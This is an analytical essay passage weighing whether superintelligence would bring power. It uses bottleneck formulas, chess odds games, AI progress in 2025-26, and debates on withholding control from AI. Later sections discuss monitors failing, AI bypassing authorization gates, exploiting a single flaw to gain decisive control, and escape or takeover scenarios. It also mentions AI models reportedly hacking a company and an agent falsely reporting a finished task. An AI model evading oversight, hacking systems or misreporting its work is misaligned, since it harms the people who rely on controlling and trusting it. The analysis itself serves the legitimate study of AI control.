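| Intrinsic complexity | the motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | invent tools that measure a complex system or intervene in it more precisely |
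| Constraints from humans | laws on clinical trials; people's habits | help to reform the trial system |
| Physical laws | nothing travels faster than light | nothing |

Amodei thinks these factors limit intelligence at first, but that it increasingly "routes around" all of them except the laws of physics. He predicts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years of progress in ten is the same average speed, but ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, each building on the last, while AI runs many projects in parallel. A single year may be too short for even one round.

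His case for high returns in biology rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of all progress. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often began with little money. This evidence is suggestive, but early success brings better laboratories and colleagues, which make later success more likely. And CRISPR looks obvious only in hindsight, because biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of other curious facts that led nowhere.

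Amodei expects AI to help create better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effects. Some who hold the superintelligence view have concluded that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. They argue that a mind vastly smarter than people would get around what look like basic bottlenecks and do far stranger things than cure diseases, such as build molecular machines within a few years. Their opponents answer that a country of geniuses working at many times human speed is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and that believing in such a system doesn't commit anyone to a particular estimate of what it would achieve.

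The second position is the better reading of the word, because defining superintelligence by cognitive ability leaves its effects open. The remaining disagreement could be about how intelligent machines can become, how hard the world is to change, or how far a well-behaved AI would hold itself back. Amodei said in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubts a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems such as those in biology. This suggests that he and his critics disagree mainly about how hard the world is to change.

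The limits Amodei describes also apply less to a hostile AI than to a helpful one. When he lists constraints from humans, he says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. In the same interview he conceded that an AI with no concern for people might go to Mars and build a society of automated factories, while an AI meant to improve human society can't go faster than people can adapt. A ban on dangerous experiments slows only the researchers who obey it. A hostile AI would still face the limits set by physics, data and the speed of cells, and it would have to work without the open cooperation of laboratories and governments. Amodei uses the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about risks, so he evidently doesn't think bottlenecks make such a system safe.

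### The bottleneck formula

Computer scientists have a formula for the effect of a bottleneck, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction $p$ of a process becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes ten years and AI makes 90% of the work 100 times as fast. Nine years of work shrink to 0.09 years, or about a month, and the remaining year is unchanged. The project now takes 1.09 years, so it is about 9.2 times as fast. If AI did the nine years of work instantly, the project would still take a year, which is ten times as fast. Going from a hundredfold speed-up to an infinite one therefore saves only about a month, because the slow tenth of the work accounts for almost all the time that is left.

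The formula is correct for a fixed list of steps, but a clever agent may change the list. If it redesigned the year-long step to take three months, the project would take about four months and be 29 times as fast as at the start. If it skipped that step, the project would be more than 100 times as fast.

Drug trials look like a fixed step, but they could shrink. Amodei says that much of their slowness comes from the need to evaluate drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of the effect's size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. More effective drugs would make trials smaller without any change in the rules. AI could also save time by choosing better candidates. If one drug in ten passes a year-long trial and a company tests one drug at a time, it needs ten years of trials on average for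 each success. If half passed, it would need two years, although each trial would still take a year. Neither improvement would shorten the wait to find out whether a drug slows ageing over several decades.

The formula also measures how long one project takes, not how many projects people can finish. A hundred teams working at once may produce a hundred times as many results, even if each takes as long as before, unless they need the same scarce resource, such as volunteers for trials. The formula can be too optimistic, because speeding up one step may add work to another. For example, faster programming can leave people with more code to check.

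Economists describe the question as whether intelligence and physical means are complements or substitutes. Let $x$ stand for physical means and $y$ for intelligence, both starting at 1. If output is $2xy/(x+y)$, they are complements, and raising intelligence to 100 increases output only from 1 to 1.98, with a limit of 2 however high intelligence goes. If output is $(x+y)/2$, they are substitutes, and the same increase raises output to 50.5. Most real tasks probably lie between these cases. Even with complements, an agent can raise the limit if it uses its intelligence to gain more physical means.

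### Chess with missing pieces

Chess gives an unusually precise measure of how far skill can replace resources, because a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some of the pieces. Odds games are also a better comparison for superintelligence than Stockfish playing an ordinary game, where both sides start with the same pieces.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested Stockfish in this way. Titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, could beat it with an extra queen by trading off pieces until the queen decided the game. An extra rook was much harder to exploit, and titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. The experiment seemed to show that a large enough advantage in resources defeats superhuman skill fairly easily.

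Engines built for such games have since done far better. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is far behind it rates most attacks as having little value. The new engines are versions of Leela Chess Zero, which is based on a neural network. According to a commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, they are designed to play against strong but fallible humans, and they keep the position complicated until the opponent makes a mistake. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, has reported on a tournament (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025), a contest with a $300 prize (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026) and matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world (*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

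| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| no rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| no rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 |
| no knight | a few minutes | Nakamura | won 14–2 |
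| no queen, against an opponent with one knight missing | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize, after several other grandmasters failed. These results show that skill can make up for a surprising amount of missing material. An extra rook normally decides a game between two masters, but in Jerusalem nobody who started a rook ahead beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97% on the chess site Lichess.

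How far skill can make up for missing pieces in these games also depends on the opponent's weaknesses and the time allowed. Stockfish and Leela are both far stronger than any human in ordinary chess, so the difference between them when they give odds comes largely from training to exploit human weaknesses. A perfect opponent with an extra rook would make no mistakes for Leela to exploit. Kaufman estimates that people playing Leela without a rook perform about 600 rating points better in slow games than in fast ones, and a player rated 600 points above another normally expects to score about 97%. He thinks that with 90 minutes on the clock, an international master, one rank below grandmaster, should break even against Leela without a rook, and a strong grandmaster against Leela without a knight. Similarly, a superintelligence that acted much faster than people would leave them little time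 to think, and laws or procedures that forced it to wait would give them more.

Some differences between chess and the world would hinder an AI seeking power, and others would help it. Leela has the complete rules, a full view of the board and pieces that always obey. By December 2025, its odds versions had played more than a million games online. An AI would get no such practice at taking over governments, and it would rely partly on people, who could refuse or change sides. Its opponents could also bring in allies, change the rules or stop playing. But a chess player knows from the first move that there is an opponent, while people might not notice an AI's preparations. The world also offers many more kinds of move than chess, including some that nobody has thought of, so there may be more for a cleverer player to find.

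The matches also bar human players from consulting a chess program. With an extra rook and an ordinary program's help, even a beginner should beat Leela, so Kaufman refused to pay the prize to anyone suspected of using one. No such rule would stop people from using other AI systems against a superintelligence.

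## What has happened as AI has become more capable

The years 2025 and 2026 give a rough test, outside games like chess, of whether intelligence brings power, because AI systems became far more capable while laws, laboratories and workplaces changed much more slowly. The effects of AI should have grown steeply too if power depends mainly on cognitive ability, and lagged behind if it depends mainly on institutions and physical means. The test is only partial, since effects can come years after the abilities that cause them, and the systems in wide use were not superintelligences.

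### Proofs and puzzles

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools established that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several proof checkers accepted the reasoning. These checks didn't require anyone to read the whole proof or trust the AI. Mathematicians still have to work out what the new ideas in the proof are.

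A month earlier, an internal Claude model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false unknowns can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three unknowns. Trying all the combinations takes about $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis was that even the best method needs an exponent that grows in proportion to $n$. The new method takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows.

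According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an AI model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. In the process, it wrote 14 million tokens (pieces of words), roughly as much text as a hundred novels. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, so the discovery is a reason not to treat every supposed limit on computation as permanent. But its practical effect may be small. The formula describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so we can't tell from it whether the method beats existing programs on any puzzle that an engineer or codebreaker needs to solve.

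ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, is a little closer to acting in the world. It puts an AI into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, so the AI has to explore, remember and plan. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but scored 70.3% with the standard setup. Changing the software around the model therefore added about 30 points.

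These methods also spread quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual contest on an older version of the test rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The winning programs are open source and can run offline.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over. A real AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis, and no takeover followed. This is evidence against any claim that such mathematical ability immediately brings decisive power. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because Sable also escaped its developer and set out to gain power.

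### The joint predictions a year later

In a November 2025 article in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published their shared expectations, several of which are specific enough to check.

| Expectation in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, one AI system may match or beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks, possibly even ARC-AGI-3 | Close on ARC-AGI-3: 100% with a special setup, 70.3% with the standard one |
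| In early 2029, AI will probably still be unable to discover new science independently | Already wrong for mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| In early 2029, people will probably still have jobs doing most things | Holding so far |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website | Too early to judge |

The expectation about science failed more than two years before its date. A defender could argue that mathematics is not science, since the statement did not define "new science". A defender could also argue that the 3-SAT model did not have to think of the question, which was already famous. That argument is weak, because a physicist who finds a particle that others have been looking for has still discovered something. The Riemann proof is a less clear case than the 3-SAT algorithm, because Alpöge guided the work.

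All five signatories shared the expectation, so its failure doesn't automatically favour either camp, but it does show that both underestimated how fast AI would improve at this kind of work. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *AI 2027*, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement, they had made those dates two to four years later. The results of 2026 are a reason to doubt that revision. Narayanan and Kapoor had always allowed for rapid progress in AI methods, so their view would be weakened more if the same success reached fields where researchers must collect new data.

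In the flight example, the signatories said only that a failure would not surprise them much, which is hardly a prediction. Their reasoning is more useful. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient departure time but won't send a customer to London instead of Paris. An AI might usually do better than the agent but occasionally get lost on the website, book nothing and report that it had finished. If it fails once in 200 bookings, it will still be very useful to a traveller who checks the ticket, but a firm that makes 10,000 bookings without checking them will have 50 stranded customers.

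### Science that needs experiments

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that disciplines will speed up at different rates, depending on how easily they can check results, which would explain why mathematics moved first. Lean made checking mathematical results almost effortless. Testing a new drug still requires patients, though AI may help to find them faster by searching health records for people who qualify for a trial.

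AI has also been worse at producing the ideas, so easy checking is not the only difference. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether AI agents could propose the mechanism behind scientific observations. The best combination was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a library of scientific instructions. On one of the benchmark's scores, it fell 22.7 points short of a reference explanation on easy tasks and 32.1 points short on hard ones. The instructions made two other models faster but did not consistently improve their hypotheses. OpenAI had already released a stronger generation of models when the paper appeared in October, so the gap may have narrowed since.

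The best evidence on how AI has changed ordinary research is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. At that rate, someone who works 40 hours a week could do the same work in about 33, or about 1.2 times as fast.

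Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has five and a quarter hours left.

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. The bottleneck formula explains how a backlog can grow. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten good experiments a month and has the staff to carry out ten. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still carries out ten experiments, and its backlog grows by ten every month.

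Extra ideas can still be useful when the backlog is growing. A laboratory that can choose the best ten of 20 experiments should learn more than one that thought of only ten, provided that somebody can tell which are best. That takes judgement about ideas, where *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* found AI weak. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tendency towards safer questions, which would reduce the value of the additional work.

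The survey could exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the scientists estimated their own savings and came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI. Frequent users may also generate more ideas and so have unusually long backlogs, which could lead the survey to exaggerate the bottleneck too.

Laboratory robots could in principle remove the bottleneck. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that existing systems can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for most researchers. Even an AI that designs a perfect experiment therefore still needs people to pay for the equipment and often to handle the animals.

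The scientists also decide what happens to the AI's suggestions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked the AI to suggest what to study. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to improve or assess it.

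An AI that proposes what to study has some influence over science, because it can suggest ideas that scientists wouldn't have thought of. But the scientist can ignore the proposal, and the AI can't take it to another laboratory. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked the AI for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed greater expertise. It is unclear why they didn't do so after the rest. The answers may have been good enough, or the scientists may have checked them elsewhere or trusted the AI too much.

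### Growth and jobs

If AI had already transformed the economy, national statistics should show it. In May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, described US economic growth as average and noted that unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed especially easy to automate. Thompson also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end without supervision, "not even translator or customer support associate".

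Chollet's standard is a good test of whether AI can work without people, but a poor measure of how much it affects them. If two translators with AI could check and correct as much text as ten used to translate, eight might lose their jobs even though AI still could not do the job alone. The unemployment rate is also an imprecise measure, since it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and students who stay at university because firms are hiring fewer beginners.

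Total economic growth is no better a measure of what AI can do. Building a data centre adds to a country's output even if the AI inside it never helps anyone, so strong growth could reflect what investors expect from AI. Output per hour of work is a more direct measure. AI's effect on it depends on how many hours people use AI and how much more they get done in those hours.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At both ends of the range, the gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which means people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI.

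If the gain per hour stayed at 25%, AI would have to be used for a fifth of all working hours to raise productivity by 5%, but a twentieth would be enough if the gain rose to 100%. Both the hours and the gain per hour have probably increased since 2024, because the models are much better. The calculation still shows how a technology can have hundreds of millions of users and barely affect productivity statistics. But it leaves out agents that work unsupervised, whose output doesn't depend on how long a person spends with them.

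### Who sets the pace of adoption

The 40% figure is high by historical standards. People adopted generative AI faster than personal computers, which only 20% of Americans had adopted three years after the first mass-market models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how much people use each. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 essay in Lee Vinsel's newsletter How to Think About Technology, likewise calls the adoption of AI normal and even boring.

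Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence mainly from decisions where mistakes can cause serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for example to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this slow adoption largely to safety, because it is harder to predict how a complex model will behave in every situation. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, often enforce this caution.

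The AI Futures Project thinks these examples belong to the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy a specialised system, connect it to its records and train its staff. A chatbot requires none of these steps. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, even though some lawyers embarrassed themselves by citing cases the AI had invented. In a survey of US government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

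Errors did not always slow adoption. In July 2025 Grok, the AI built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned.

These examples show that caution does not slow every use of AI in serious work. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite claim that it does, and the doctors and lawyers fit the early, individual stage of diffusion in their account. Doctors use AI, but it has not gained the authority to treat anyone. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still signs the prescription and can lose her licence over it. However, their view counts both slow and fast uptake as normal, so it is difficult to test with figures on uptake alone.

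The AI Futures Project's most interesting example involves much more power. The tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025 followed a formula that made little economic sense, and four popular AI models recommended the same approach when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied that it had used AI. The resemblance is weak evidence at most, since both the models and the officials could have learned such a formula from other people. But if an official did consult a chatbot, a few minutes of use affected trade with most of the world. Measuring AI's influence by hours of use would miss this, just as the few minutes a week that people spend on Amazon don't reflect its importance.

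Even then, the effect would have come from the president's authority to set tariffs, since the same formula in a student's essay would have had no such effect. The example illustrates how AI can influence events through people who already have power. That influence can grow without any increase in the AI's cognitive ability if more of them ask for its advice.

The argument that the boldest users set the pace depends most on armies and AI companies. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The contracts are good evidence that armed forces will adopt AI sooner than hospitals, but weaker evidence that military power has changed, since an army can buy a technology years before it learns to fight with it.

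Caution about errors is only one reason for slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues criticize bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Making these systems more reliable would not be enough to end the opposition, because it comes from people who want to protect existing jobs and institutions. This supports the normal technology view's prediction of delay but weakens its explanation that caution about errors is the cause. It also suggests that delay will be shortest in organisations whose leaders can order a change and whose staff or customers can't block it.

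### Observations that would separate the views

Most of what happened in 2025 and 2026 fits both the superintelligence view and the normal technology view. Both allowed for rapidly rising test scores, widespread personal use and cautious adoption by hospitals, and under both, most people would likely keep their jobs for now. An observation that both views predict does little to decide between them. Suppose ordinary economic growth in the first half of 2026 had a 90% chance under the normal technology view and an 80% chance under the superintelligence view. Someone who initially found the views equally likely should, after seeing that growth, put the normal technology view at only about 53%.

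Cyberattacks are a weak test for the same reason. Better AI can make them more effective almost at once, which fits the AI Futures Project's point about bold users, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect slow adoption to delay misuse either. When a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a company, the criminal chooses the victim and keeps the money, so the attack increases a person's power. An attack in which an AI chose the target and controlled the proceeds would be a different kind of evidence.

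Experimental science is a better test. If models keep improving while laboratories' backlogs keep growing, limits outside the AI are still slowing research. The superintelligence view predicts that better systems will eventually get around these limits by choosing more informative experiments, designing cheaper equipment or learning more from existing data. If the time from a new hypothesis to a confirmed result fell in a field such as biology, that would be strong evidence for this view. More hypotheses or papers would not be strong evidence, because AI can increase both without anyone learning more about the world.

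The two views also disagree about AI research, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect its open-ended parts to keep requiring people. The 3-SAT result doesn't settle this, since a computer could check the answer. They would be wrong if AI agents began to produce research directions that experts judged better than their own, and the experts' contribution no longer made a difference. Jobs would be a slower test, since Narayanan doesn't expect them to change suddenly.

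The best evidence would come from how AI systems gain power. In the cases so far, people supplied the computers, chose most of the problems and decided what to do with the answers. If AI systems end up running companies and armies because people appoint them, that will fit the social-power view at least as well as the superintelligence view. It would be much better evidence that intelligence can make up for a weak start if a system began with little money and no legal standing, and gained equipment, staff and influence faster than capable people could from the same position. The comparison with people is essential because even a mediocre trader can get rich from a rising market or a famous name.

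## Whether people can withhold power from a more capable system

AI systems have had little power of their own partly because people have given them little. Some writers think this will remain true however capable AI becomes, because a system can do only what its access, permissions and standing allow. Access determines what it can reach, such as a database or a laboratory robot. Permissions determine what it may do there, so an AI that can read a company's accounts may still be unable to pay an invoice. Standing is other people's willingness to treat its decisions as binding, which Patel considers the main source of a president's power. If these writers are right, people can build a system far more intelligent than themselves and still choose how much power it has.

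Burglars are an obvious exception to the idea that power is granted, since nobody grants them access. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased AI models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who hold this view can accept such cases, but they then have to argue that good security makes access hard to steal and that greater intelligence would not make it much easier.

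### A formula for intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses the claim as a formula. An agent's effect on the world is

$$IKC + KC + C$$

where each letter is a score from 0 to 1:

- $I$ is intelligence, meaning how efficiently the agent picks out hypotheses that prove correct, given what it already knows.
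- $K$ is knowledge that the agent can use for the task.
- $C$ is control, the set of actions that the agent's permissions, tools and physical access let it carry out. It is close to what others call affordances.

The first term represents new discoveries, the second the use of existing know-how, and the third what an agent can do without understanding much. Every term contains $C$, so an agent with no control has no effect. Luuk illustrates the importance of knowledge with Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experiments that prompted the theory. Luuk illustrates the importance of control with leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm, with little understanding of economics or public health.

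Suppose that an agent has half the knowledge it could use. The table shows how its total effect changes with the other two scores.

| Intelligence | Knowledge | Control | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

On Luuk's scale, ten times as much intelligence raises the total by less than a third, while ten times as much control raises it tenfold. The scale stops at 1 because Luuk assumes that intelligence beyond that point makes no real difference. Without this ceiling, setting $I$ to 10 with control at 0.1 would give a total of only 0.65. At that level of control, intelligence would have to reach 37 to match the total of 2 that an agent with an intelligence of 1 has under full control.

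These results follow from the way Luuk wrote the formula, which clearly expresses the view that control matters most but is not evidence for it. The formula equals $C(1 + K + IK)$, so doubling control always doubles the total, while going from no intelligence to superintelligence can never raise it by more than half. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law, and chose it as the simplest expression that fits his assumptions, but other expressions fit them equally well. For example, if the first term counted a hundred times as much, an agent without knowledge or control would still gain nothing from intelligence, but the first tenfold increase in the table would raise the total from 0.65 to 5.15.

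### Whether intelligence can win control

The formula also treats control as independent of intelligence, which supporters of the superintelligence view deny. They expect an intelligent agent to use whatever control it has to get more. Suppose that two agents each start with a control score of 0.01, and that the less intelligent one increases its control by 10% a month and the more intelligent one by 50%. The more intelligent agent reaches full control in less than a year, while the other takes about four years. Luuk's formula could describe both agents correctly in any given month and still leave out the main effect of intelligence, which is to make control grow faster.

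Luuk lists what would have to happen for a superintelligence to gain catastrophic power within a couple of weeks. It would need to already have the crucial knowledge or acquire it quickly, and then turn that knowledge into control just as quickly. The knowledge and control together would have to be enough for a catastrophe, and the system would have to misuse them. Luuk thinks the search for knowledge will usually be too slow if it requires physical experiments. Institutions can also slow the step from knowledge to control, for example by requiring two people's approval or a physical key for important actions, so that persuading one employee is not enough.

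To test these ideas, Luuk simulated agents searching through a pool of hypotheses, most of them useless. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of one at random. A test takes the same time whichever agent runs it, but 100 times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one. In some runs, ten important hypotheses require authorization, which makes testing them take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table shows the average time each agent took to make all the progress it could.

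| Setting | Ordinary agent (intelligence 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (intelligence 0.9) | Superintelligent agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no authorization | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times as fast |
| Digital, with authorization | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times as fast |
| Physical, no authorization | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times as fast |
| Physical, with authorization | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times as fast |

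Luuk concludes that authorization slows superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the simulation's digital setting, authorization made the superintelligent agent take about five times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But in absolute terms the superintelligent agent lost less time, 41 units compared with the ordinary agent's 56. The agents also always wait for authorization, because the simulation gives them no way to persuade the gatekeeper or bypass the requirement. It therefore measures how much authorization delays an agent that complies, while the dispute is over whether a superintelligence would have to comply.

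Luuk argues that superintelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent can gain decisive authority. The agent would have to find a flaw that leads to such authority, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before the defenders responded. Whether it could do all this depends on how people built the particular system. Some people assume that every sufficiently complex system has such a flaw and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk concedes that if they are right, limiting control is ultimately futile and only alignment can protect people.

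This is a good reply for any single system, but an AI may need to find only one way in. If 100 separate systems could each give it decisive control, and each had a 1% chance of containing a flaw it could exploit in time, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. With only five such systems, it would be about 5%. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by reducing the number of systems that could give anyone decisive control. Luuk accepts that protection is weakest where everything is digital, as with money transfers made at machine speed. Businesses also have an incentive to give AI wide permissions and remove approvals that slow it down.

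### Control by limiting access

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for withholding power in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject two extremes, relying on an AI with good values to make safety decisions and having a person approve everything it does. They expect the second to fail because reviewers will start approving actions automatically, or because firms that use it will lose to less careful competitors. If an AI made 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, a single reviewer would have about 29 seconds for each.

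Many options lie between these extremes. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring lets a person step in when the system behaves unexpectedly, without having to watch every action. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, is to give each system only the access its task requires. An AI that schedules operations for a hospital needs the surgeons' timetables, but not the payroll or the power to order drugs. Engineers can also make actions reversible, build in automatic stops, and use simple, reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

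These measures limit the damage from mistakes as well as from hostile plans, so they are useful even if nobody knows what an AI is trying to do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that relying on a model's judgement can make people less safe, because the model may need extensive access to a user's personal information to judge whether a request is harmful. That access conflicts with the principle of least privilege and gives attackers more to steal.

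"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that control will become a large part of human work, much as factory workers went from manual labour to monitoring and programming machines. It also predicts that the market will encourage control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Its best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, known for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety. This is some evidence that competition can reward control, but it comes from a handful of companies in an industry where failures are easy to see. An AI that slowly accumulates unnecessary permissions, by contrast, may cause no accident for years.

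Narayanan and Kapoor say that the control problem is much easier to solve if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, and especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Since they wrote, AI has beaten expert persuaders in written conversations, though not at the harder task of getting people to act against their own interests. Any safeguard that depends on one person refusing is weaker if AI can argue better than the people who now try to influence that person.

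The AI Futures Project agrees that control is important to a safety plan while AI remains close to the human level. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the group thinks ordinary security fails against a far more capable opponent. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop any attacker except Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, which nothing will stop.

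Ordinary computer security rests on assumptions that a superintelligence might break. Defenders assume that their own tools, such as spam filters, aren't working against them, that attackers will spend less on attacking them than a state could, and that hackers will never overturn the legal order that protects their victims. Intelligence agencies can't assume all this, so they work hard to make sure that their own staff are loyal. The AI Futures Project considers this the equivalent of alignment and would rather avoid having a superintelligent enemy than try to keep one out.

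The comparison with Mossad, like Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a modern army, gives the stronger side its resources from the start, since Mossad has a state's money, staff and legal protection. The point about trusting one's own tools is stronger because it doesn't require the AI to have any resources. Using one AI to monitor another fails when the monitor is too weak to notice a problem or shares the other's goals. Intelligence agencies also limit each officer to the secrets the job requires, which supports combining loyalty with limited access. The remaining disagreement is about how long limits on access would hold as AI improved.

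### Overseeing what people cannot understand

People have to maintain these limits, and they can intervene in time only if they can tell that something is wrong. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume a rough parity of understanding. Legislators let central bankers set interest rates because they can assess the results and take the authority back. This relationship could reverse with a superintelligence, which would understand its overseers far better than they understood it.

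Rost considers a superintelligence with limited authority to govern and asks whether it could meet six requirements:

- legitimacy
- accountability
- the possibility of correcting it or shutting it down
- freedom from domination for the people under its authority
- limits on the scope of its authority
- institutions that remain sound under stress

Rost finds structural failures in four of these. Better institutions might keep the AI's authority within its limits and make the arrangement resilient, but solving the other two problems would require new political theory. Citizens can't endorse reasons they can't understand, and they aren't free from domination if they have no effective way to contest the AI's decisions, even if it treats them well. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. People could therefore take a superintelligence's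 advice and still refuse to give it authority.

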